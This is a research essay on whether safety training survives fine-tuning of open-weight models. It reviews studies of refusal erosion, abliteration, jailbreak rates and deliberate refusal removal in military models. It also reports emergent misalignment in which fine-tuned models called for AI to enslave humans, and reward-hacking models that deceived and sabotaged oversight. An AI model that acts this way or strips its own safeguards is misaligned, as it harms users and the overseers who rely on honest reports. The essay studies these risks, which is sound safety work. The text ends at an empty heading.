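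In August 2026 Harvey, an OpenAI-backed American company that sells AI to law firms, introduced Tenet, a legal model built on Kimi K3 and so far available only as a research preview. Harvey had previously relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 met every requirement in 26.7% of tasks on a version of Harvey's own benchmark, against 14.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Harvey also cites open models' lower price per word processed, and says it wants law firms to be able to "own their intelligence".

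Harvey calls its starting point "a Kimi K3 base", where "base" is again ambiguous. Harvey almost certainly means the finished model, including its post-training, because it compares Tenet with the scores of "base" Kimi K3 on public leaderboards.

To make Tenet, Harvey wrote about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each had a short instruction like one a law partner might send, a set of client files, and a list of points that good work should contain, about 50 on average. The model tried each assignment eight times in its own workspace, searching the files and drafting documents. Another Kimi model graded the attempts against the list, and training made the behaviour behind the better attempts more likely. This took about 150 Nvidia GPUs and two months. Fireworks AI, which did the training with Harvey, says Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen assignments as Kimi K3, at $5.92 each compared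 with $5.62 for Kimi K3.

Harvey's reward covered legal content and conciseness but not refusals or politics, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about those subjects either stayed the same or changed by accident. Kimi K3 had few effective safeguards against computer break-ins to pass on. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks on software or attempting to break into a simulated company network.

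Harvey did train for one kind of honesty, in a separate tool that extracts facts from thousands of documents. It fine-tuned the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with a reward for precise citations, and the model learned to abstain when a question didn't apply and to stop padding its references. Harvey trained the model this way because lawyers need that behavior, and an army that needs truthful reports has the same motive to train for them itself.

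Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a security breach after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems, and its staff wanted a language model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they first tried Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, on their own hardware and finished in hours what usually takes days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords in-house. Hugging Face said explicitly that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

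Some of those guardrails may have been external filters, but a refusal inside the weights would have been just as much of an obstacle. GLM-5.2 has its own refusals, but their pattern is close to ideal for a security team. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tests that asked it to build a working attack without stating a bad purpose.

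Spreading refusals by publishing weights is difficult because the users whose work runs into refusals are the most likely to pick another model. A military laboratory choosing between two equally capable releases would pick the one that refuses less, so making a model refuse more also makes the laboratory less likely to use it.

### Whether values travel with weights

The US government has made spreading values a policy aim. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for leading open models "founded on American values", on the grounds that open models could become global standards in business and academic research and so have geostrategic value. That argument is sufficient for influence or market share, but it holds for values only if they survive in what other people build from the models.

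The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and those evaluations are some of the best evidence that a developer's politics end up in its models' weights. In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. How often a model repeats party positions depends heavily on the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an American company that tested it only in English would have seen about a quarter of the agreement found in Chinese.

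CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, resisting public jailbreaks moderately well, but it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers and the American models with their developers' external filters switched on, so the weights don't account for all of the gap between them. CAISI also belongs to a government with a stake in the results. The Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when announcing the DeepSeek results. I still think the direction of the findings is right, because researchers with no such stake have found similar political behaviour.

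*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that DeepSeek's R1 censors itself even when someone runs it privately, without the company's filters. The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models were willing to answer. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but it skipped the reasoning on these prompts. It gave a stock reply favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in 2.7%. Because the dataset includes only prompts that R1 censored, these percentages show what form the censorship takes, not how common it is.

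*Information Suppression in Large Language Models (2025)* reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek's official service. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply, but comparing expected with actual answers revealed a good deal of subtler censorship. Much of what DeepSeek's training put into R1 therefore shows up more as a tendency in its answers than as refusals, and counting refusals would miss nearly all of it.

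### Adopters who did not care

Nvidia's policy was to leave adapting DeepSeek's R1 to the developers who used it. In January 2025 it began offering the model to businesses on its own software, at $4,500 per GPU per year. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tested the trial version and found no sign of retraining. The model called Taiwan's "reunification" with China an unstoppable trend. Nvidia had more reason than most to object, since it has large business interests in Taiwan and its chief executive was born there.

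Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, used R1 to help train a new model, Bespoke-Stratos-32B, apparently without giving politics much thought. When asked about Taiwan in both English and Chinese, the model recommended an open mind and respect for differing perspectives, then stated that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies. Some were original Chinese models, and others were derivatives that other developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls information guidance, meaning the careful selection of what people are told. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much guidance the average derivative keeps. Colville and colleagues also mention developers who "abliterated" DeepSeek models, which means they edited the weights directly to disable refusals. The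 edited models stopped refusing, but their answers still followed the official line.

Adopters who are indifferent to a model's values do inherit them, at least values of this kind, and often without knowing it. This supports the Action Plan's premise, although the evidence comes from Chinese values reaching American products. It is also the best reason so far to hope that a careless rival would inherit a model's safety training.

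### An adopter who objected

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 from which it had tried to remove Chinese censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the team built a classifier, a program that sorts text, which found 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The team then fine-tuned R1 on curated answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes a test on over 1,000 examples in several languages, graded by people and language models. The card calls the model unbiased and accurate, with its reasoning ability intact.

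The China Media Project's own tests gave different results. R1 1776 handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than R1 in English, but it had hardly changed in Chinese. Its Chinese answers included the claims that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times and that the Chinese government had done an excellent job on human rights in Xinjiang. The group tested the free version on Perplexity's service and published only a few examples, so this is weaker evidence than a large benchmark. But the examples are blatant and concern subjects that any list of 300 censored topics would include.

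Other groups have removed R1's political refusals by editing or compressing the weights, with little loss on standard tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models (2026)* calls the censorship "a substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned. I think adopters edit the behavior they check. Perplexity's customers, for example, mostly read English, and the answers that improved were the English ones.

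A Chinese laboratory that built on an American model would be in Perplexity's position with a stronger motive, since a public chatbot that gave American answers about Taiwan would get its owner into trouble. It would test the model in Chinese on the topics its regulators care about, and would probably succeed in changing those answers. It would leave alone whatever it didn't think to check, which might include the model's habit of admitting mistakes. The case for release depends on a rival inheriting traits like that one, but these studies measured opinions about Taiwan and did not test whether the habit survives.

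There are two reasons to expect political slant to outlast safety behavior. First, some of the slant probably comes from pretraining, because much Chinese text about Taiwan repeats the state's position, whereas a model learns most of its refusals in post-training. Second, an adopter's own training seldom affects the slant but can weaken refusals. Harvey's 1,750 assignments gave Tenet few occasions to discuss Xinjiang, but all of them rewarded it for following instructions.

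## Why further training wears safety away

A law firm's supplier fine-tunes a model on legal work, and the convoy navy would fine-tune its assistant on convoys. Neither intends to weaken the model's refusals, but fine-tuning can do so anyway, partly because it usually measures how well the model does the new task and not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### What the loss leaves out

Call the downloaded weights θ and the changes that fine-tuning makes to them Δθ. The training set has m examples, each with standing instructions s, a user's message u and a target answer a. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write ordinary fine-tuning as a search for the Δθ that makes this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

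L(Δθ) = Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), for i = 1 to m

Here p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the target answer. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, except that it applies only to the words of the answer.

The sum covers only the m examples. Suppose two sets of changes predict the navy's 40,000 convoy orders equally well, but the model still refuses to explain nerve gas under only one of them. Both have exactly the same loss, so the training program treats them as equally good. Unless someone adds examples or a further term to protect the refusals, the refusals survive only if the changes happen not to affect them.

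Nothing protects a model's refusals during further training, and they share their weights with everything else the model does. The training data weakens them because in almost every example, someone asks for something and gets it. Training a model on forty thousand convoy-planning instructions, each with a compliant answer, therefore teaches it to comply with requests as well as to plan convoys.

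Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-Chat and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two common sets of everyday instructions and answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each model went through the data once, and the team used the officially recommended settings for Llama. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmful compliance rate below is the share of answers that scored 5.

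| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Safety wore away only partly, as most requests still failed to get a fully harmful answer. Careless settings, namely larger training steps and smaller batches of examples, generally raised the harmful compliance rate. The damage was also uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. Deliberate removal is far more thorough. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20.

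### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a little further training can undo so much because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests. Such an opening prevents most harmful answers even without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The pretrained model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin that way don't go on to help.

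To locate the effect of safety training, the team compared the chat model with the pretrained one word by word. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to a next word w, and Q(w) the probability from the pretrained model, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w)), summed over all possible next words

D is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and large when the chat model assigns high probability to words that are unlikely under the pretrained model. On a set of harmful answers, D was high for the first few words and much lower after that.

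Suppose an answer to a harmful request can begin only with "I cannot" or "Sure". In this invented example, the chat model gives these openings probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the pretrained model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. With natural logarithms, D = 0.98 × log(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.95), or about 2.84. Ten words into a harmful answer, the chat model might give the two most likely next words probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the pretrained model might give them 0.75 and 0.25. D is then about 0.006.

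A language model gives every possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The odds between two words depend only on the gap between their scores. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give odds of 49 to 1, which is a gap of log 49, or about 3.9. Suppose fine-tuning on helpful answers raises the score of "Sure" relative to "I cannot", and that 80% of the answers that begin with "Sure" are harmful, while none that begin with "I cannot" are.

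| Rise in the relative score of "Sure" | Answers that begin with "Sure" | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 29% | 23% |
| 5 | 75% | 60% |

The first one-point rise in the score of a compliant opening barely changes the model's answers, but the next few points make it far more likely to comply. A model can therefore pass a safety test early in fine-tuning and fail badly soon afterwards, without learning anything new about nerve gas. The information was in the weights from pretraining, and the model withheld it because a refusal scored narrowly higher as the opening of its answer.

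Safety training affects only the opening of an answer because neither of its usual methods covers what comes later. When people write example answers, they don't write a harmful first half followed by a refusal. When a developer instead rewards the model's own answers, a model that always refuses at once almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. Qi's team tracked how a model's answers changed during fine-tuning meant to remove refusals and found the largest change in the first few words. They infer that the same change explains why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety, and later work supports this.

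### Pretraining pulls back

Training on harmless data might be expected to knock refusals about at random. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a reason why the change should go towards compliance in particular: a disturbed model falls back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since good prediction allows short codes, and ask how much worse it compresses each dataset after a small amount of new training. They derive an inverse relation to size:

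(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset) ≈ the same for every dataset

Further training affects a model somewhat like a pull on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. The model's fit to its safety data is the weaker spring because there is much less of that data. One derivation predicts that if the pretraining data is 10,000 times the size of the safety data, further training will reduce the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model learned all the data together, which is not how developers train, so the exact ratio deserves little trust.

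Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. Among versions of Qwen with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also lost safety faster, as did models with more pretraining. If that continues at larger scale, the large, heavily pretrained models most attractive to a rival would lose their safety most easily. These tests show that training on unsafe examples quickly undoes safety training, but they provide less evidence about whether training on convoy orders would weaken it at all.

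### Routing and curvature

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used harmless data and looked inside the model. After training on 100 benign examples, the rate at which some models complied with harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, far above what Qi found with much more data. One possible reason is that the model Guo's team studied most closely got its safety training from a research dataset, Align-10k, and may have had weaker refusals than a commercial release.

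A model processes a prompt in successive layers, and the researchers measured after each one how strongly its internal state favoured refusal words over compliance words. In the safety-trained model, the refusal signal was stronger by the last layers. After benign fine-tuning, it still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. The team then copied internal states from one model into the other, layer by layer, and found that the final layer had the most influence on which signal was stronger. On their account, the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but the "routing" from that detection to a refusal has broken. Accuracy on science questions, by comparison, fell only about 10% in their control test.

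Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning should hit such a small target at all. Suppose 100 of a model's 7 billion independent directions of change matter for safety. A random step would put about one part in 70 million of its squared length into them, which is harmless. Their answer is that fine-tuning doesn't travel in a straight line. If g is the gradient, the direction in which the fine-tuning loss rises fastest, then after training for a short time t the weights have moved by about

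−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

The first term is the initial direction, which may miss the safety-relevant directions entirely. The second term describes how that direction bends as the weights change, and the bend can point into the safety-relevant directions. If it does, movement into them grows with t². Harm grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training multiplies the harm by 16. This holds only early in training.

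Springer and colleagues call the decline "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they didn't measure the bend itself because that would have taken too much computing power. Their results include models that hardly declined. They trained two small chat models on 100 grade-school maths problems and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where higher is less safe. Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama-3.2-3B went from 1.11 to 1.38. When they trained Llama with low-rank adaptation, which needs less computing power and leaves the original matrices unchanged, it stayed at 1.10.

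These explanations all treat safety as a small addition to a model whose abilities are spread much more widely, whether they locate it in an answer's first few words, a small dataset, the last layers or a few directions. They also imply that harmful knowledge remains in the weights. The clearest link to the first-words explanation comes from Guo and colleagues, who started a damaged model's answers with a fixed refusal phrase. This cut its harmful compliance rate by 50% without retraining.

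Studies disagree about the details of how further training weakens safety. Springer's team locates safety where small changes to the weights do great damage. Guo's team found that safety training made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to such changes across most layers, and that fine-tuning then restored some of the sensitivity near the output. Studies also disagree about which training examples cause the damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes it to examples whose target answers differ most from what the model would have said. Guo's team selected examples by how much they conflicted with safety, and found that low-conflict and random sets did about as much damage as high-conflict ones. A laboratory therefore can't count on preserving a model's refusals by removing a few bad examples.

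### How much the damage varies

The amount of safety a model loses to fine-tuning varies, even between repeats of the same training run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 saved versions of two small models on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices during training. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Researchers who trained each model only once could easily mistake that difference for the effect of a safety method.

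In the main runs, which used answers written by others, compliance rose every time. When the team had Llama write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those, the damage was far smaller, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. This suggests the harm comes from unfamiliar answers more than from training itself. However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to their pretrained versions, which would have refused few requests even before this training.

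Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* after testing a larger set of 235 models, made by fine-tuning four chat models on conversational data. They used efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Low-rank adaptation and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, tended to leave safety intact or raise it a little. Two methods that learn artificial words to place before each prompt more often lowered it.

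The effect also depended on the starting model. Llama's safety was stable, Qwen's improved slightly, and only Gemma's showed a significant average decline. Mistral's varied the most, but its developer had released it without safety training, and it initially answered only 55% of the harmful requests safely. The averages also obscured differences between topics. Safety fell on fraud, privacy violations, adult content and child abuse, but rose on malware.

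The Qwen results show that a model's family is a poor guide to how further training will affect its safety. Taraghi and colleagues found modest safety gains in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on conversations, while Springer and colleagues found that safety collapsed in a much smaller, newer Qwen trained on 100 maths problems. Adaptation that needs little computing power, the kind used for most military prototypes, may do less damage than full retraining, at least at first. Guo's team found that low-rank adaptation reduced the early collapse, but this protection weakened as training data grew.

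### When the damage goes beyond refusals

A model that answers forbidden questions may still be honest with its owner. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas, examines whether fine-tuning can also make a model dishonest. Betley and co-workers discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humans. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), it gave malicious replies about 20% of the time on unrelated tasks, up from 0% before.

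Some of that could come from fine-tuning itself, which can degrade safety whatever the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) controls for this by training one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counting only the difference. Asked to complete a passage about a friendship, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending it, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the friend with a gun.

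*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) extended the finding to bad advice on health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects caused no such misalignment. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were wrong for health advice, and once three quarters were wrong for code.

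Wang and colleagues also took a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and trained it to imitate bad answers. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the developer's safety training gave no useful protection. But when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad answers, the safety-trained version became less misaligned than the one without safety training. A rival that builds on a safety-trained model may therefore get some protection against training that rewards bad answers, but almost none against training on examples of them.

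Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it. They found an internal feature that activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. As with lost refusals, the bad behaviour draws on material from pretraining.

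Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of an evil character. They found no general direction of misalignment shared by different damaged models. The trained models behaved worse on test prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the damage was broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the model before fine-tuning.

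Emergent misalignment is also easy to miss, or to prevent by accident. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers tried to make six models misaligned by training them on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one showed significant broad misalignment, in 18% of its answers. Still, the effect is real, and even a version too weak to produce threats could matter in a model that reports to commanders.

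### What armed forces would do to a model

The best direct evidence on military fine-tuning comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for armed forces. At first sight it contradicts most of the above, because military training barely changed how often the model refused. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them, and EdgeRunner's military version refused 96.7%. On 1,500 machine-written variations, the rates were 78.5% and 77.4%.

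EdgeRunner regards the model's refusals as a defect and deliberately removed most of them. This raised the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, and lowered its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%. DeepSeek's R1 answered 66.7% of the questions without any modification.

EdgeRunner's next proposal matters more for what a derived model inherits. To reach zero refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues recommend specialising a model more deeply, with military developers doing all the post-training themselves. If the original developer had also trained the model to admit errors or accept correction, the new post-training would replace that training along with the refusals, even if nobody intended it.

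Short of that, the effect on dispositions depends on what the military data contains. In Wang's experiments the harmful ingredient was an assistant that gave its user bad answers, so accurate answers about violent subjects such as artillery are probably not the problem. Two kinds of military data look more dangerous. The first is false records, such as readiness reports that officers inflated before sending them up. A model trained to imitate them learns to misinform its own side. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* cites a study in which 1% of misaligned examples cut honest behaviour by more than 20%.

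The other is a reward that the model can earn by cheating. Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. The models scored 0% on the main test for broad misalignment, which looks for malice and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more often. The navy that rewarded plans with full fuel tanks would be training its assistant in much the same way, and a test for malice would not detect the resulting behavior.

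If Li and colleagues are right about distance, the worst behaviour would appear on prompts that resemble the armed forces' own data. Outsiders are unlikely to have such prompts. EdgeRunner, for example, keeps its military test sets private for national security reasons.

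## How safe the models built on others' weights turned out to be

In most experiments on how models lose their safety training, researchers fine-tune a model themselves and then measure the damage. Models that other people built for their own purposes are better evidence of what a rival would end up with. The closest thing to a test of the proposal is a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published in January 2025. DeepSeek started with Llama 3.3 70B, a safety-trained American model, and trained it further to improve its reasoning. The result is probably the "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory asked to run a few months later.

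### What DeepSeek did to Llama

According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company developed the written reasoning of R1, its own large model, by experimenting on a pretrained one, V3-Base. The model answered each maths, programming or logic question 16 times and earned a reward for answers that were correct and properly laid out. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, A:

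A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r is the reward for a given answer, and no part of it concerned safety. If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one.

DeepSeek added a safety reward when training R1 itself. It assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a separate model to tell the two apart. It used that model's scores only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek rated the result moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o.

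DeepSeek then trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families to imitate R1's output, so that people could have strong reasoning in models that were cheaper to run. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the training set at 800,000 examples. The largest of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, started from the chat version of Llama 3.3, so it already had Meta's safety training, which the new training could remove. It may also have learned some refusals from R1's examples, so any safety in the finished model could have come from either Meta or DeepSeek.

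DeepSeek seems to have been indifferent to whether the refusals Meta trained into its models survived. It knew the risk, since *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its protections.

### The derivative against the original

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave both models the same harmful tasks and had GPT-4o judge the responses. AirBench covers 314 kinds of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. The MITRE test consists of requests for help with 377 cyberattack techniques. The code interpreter test checks whether a model will run malicious code or try to break out of its restricted environment. In the phishing test, the model talks with a simulated victim, and the conversation counts as safe only if the model never tries to deceive the victim.

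| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, safe responses | DeepSeek's derivative, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| MITRE | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The derivative was less safe than Llama on all four tests, but the gap varied widely. Its score was 87% of Llama's on AirBench and 61% of Llama's on the code interpreter test. The gap on the MITRE test was about 18 prompts, which could be due to chance.

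Llama itself helped with almost three quarters of the attack techniques and attempted the phishing in 96% of conversations, so DeepSeek had little safety to remove on those tests. OpenAI's closed model o3-mini responded safely 80.9% and 95.0% of the time on the same two tests. A rival that preserves all of a released model's safety training still gets a model that writes phishing messages if the original did.

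The averages also don't show that safety fell in some areas and rose in others. Within AirBench, Llama was more than 20 points safer in some categories, including security risks and "operational misuses", while the derivative was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. The derivative had not simply become more compliant, since it also declined slightly more harmless requests, fully answering 94.8% of them compared with Llama's 96.8%.

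Counting safe responses understates the harm, because the derivative's unsafe answers were more useful. Zhou and colleagues took the AirBench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two models trained to predict how helpful people would find them. The derivative's answers scored higher, and the example answers were more detailed and better organised. In the phishing test, its average skill was 1.96 on a scale of 0 to 5, up from 1.61, and it gained most in building rapport with the victim. This is what one would expect if the recipient improved the model's abilities without working on its safety.

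The derivative's written reasoning was less safe than its answers on AirBench, where 40.4% of the reasoning was safe, compared with 46.0% of the answers. In some cases an R1 model wrote out harmful material in its reasoning, then identified the problem and refused, but anyone reading the reasoning could still see the material. Llama 3.3 doesn't write out separate reasoning before it answers, so Meta's safety training didn't cover that stage.

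### Later tests of the same pair

Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak results contradict their conclusion that distillation compromised Llama's safety in all their tests. Disguised harmful requests succeeded 82.11% of the time against Llama and 74.56% against the distilled derivative. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern on other prompts. The derivative refused fewer plain harmful requests than Llama (89.17% compared with 95.63%) but more disguised ones (28.25% compared with 19.50%). Reasoning can sometimes help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, though it can also lead the model to comply.

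Zhao's team also forced the derivative to skip its reasoning. It then refused 99.17% of the plain requests and 89.10% of the disguised ones. This fits the explanation that safety training mostly affects an answer's first few words, so a model that opens with reasoning gets past the point where it would have refused. But the derivative refused disguised requests more than four times as often as Llama did, so Meta's training can't account for all of its caution. Some of it may have come from R1's examples. Skipping the reasoning also cut the derivative's score on a general knowledge test from 71.57 to 41.17, so a laboratory that chose the model for its reasoning would not run it this way.

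This DeepSeek model kept its refusals better than similar models did. Zhao and colleagues tested three others, whose makers had fine-tuned safety-trained Qwen models to reason. The two original Qwen models had each refused about 95% of the plain harmful requests, but the three derivatives refused 37%, 46% and 49%. DeepSeek's model may have done better because it started from a larger model or because its fine-tuning examples contained more refusals, but nobody has tested these explanations.

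Zhang and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, also tested both models' safety in Chinese. The derivative was somewhat worse than Llama at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions (82.58% accuracy compared with 87.43%). When asked risky questions directly, it refused slightly more often (55.08% compared with 52.48%) and gave half as many harmful replies (3.46% compared with 6.91%). The researchers suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's examples made up for it. If so, the derivative's safety in Chinese comes partly from DeepSeek. On questions inviting discrimination, however, refusals fell from 25.89% for Llama to 19.80% for the derivative.

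These figures can only be compared within a single study. *COSMO-RL* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's derivative gave harmful responses 62.0% of the time on StrongReject, the benchmark from which Zhao's team took its plain harmful requests. Zhao's team found that the same model failed to refuse about 11% of those requests. The two groups may have used different versions of the prompts or different standards for a harmful response. A rival's published safety score is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has tested the original model in the same way.

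### An audit of public derivatives

DeepSeek's model is a single case, made by an unusually capable laboratory. Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's national institute for communications research (NICT), surveyed a broader collection in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They found 2,688 derivatives of four popular small models on Hugging Face, then used keywords to narrow these to about 1,300 whose descriptions discussed fine-tuning or safety. A language model checked these descriptions. Only 147 mentioned any safety-related aim or measure, which suggests that most people who adapt such models are indifferent to safety, or at least don't write about it.

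Han and Takahashi hand-picked a varied set of the better-documented derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They later added derivatives of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B. The sample is therefore not random, and it deliberately includes some models whose makers had tried to remove refusals and others built to detect unsafe content.

Four scores from 0 to 100 summarize 15 benchmarks, and higher is better for each. Safety is 100 minus the harmful compliance rate, averaged over five benchmarks, and Cyber is calculated the same way from five hacking benchmarks. Excess is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model accepts. General is its accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average fall from the safety-trained original, so a negative number is an improvement.

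| Original model | Derivatives | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Safety did not collapse in any of the four groups, and it rose slightly in two. General ability fell further than safety in all four, which is surprising if safety is the most fragile thing a model learns. But the original 1B Llama scored only 16.9 on General, so General is a poor measure for models of that size.

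### The Llama figures, one by one

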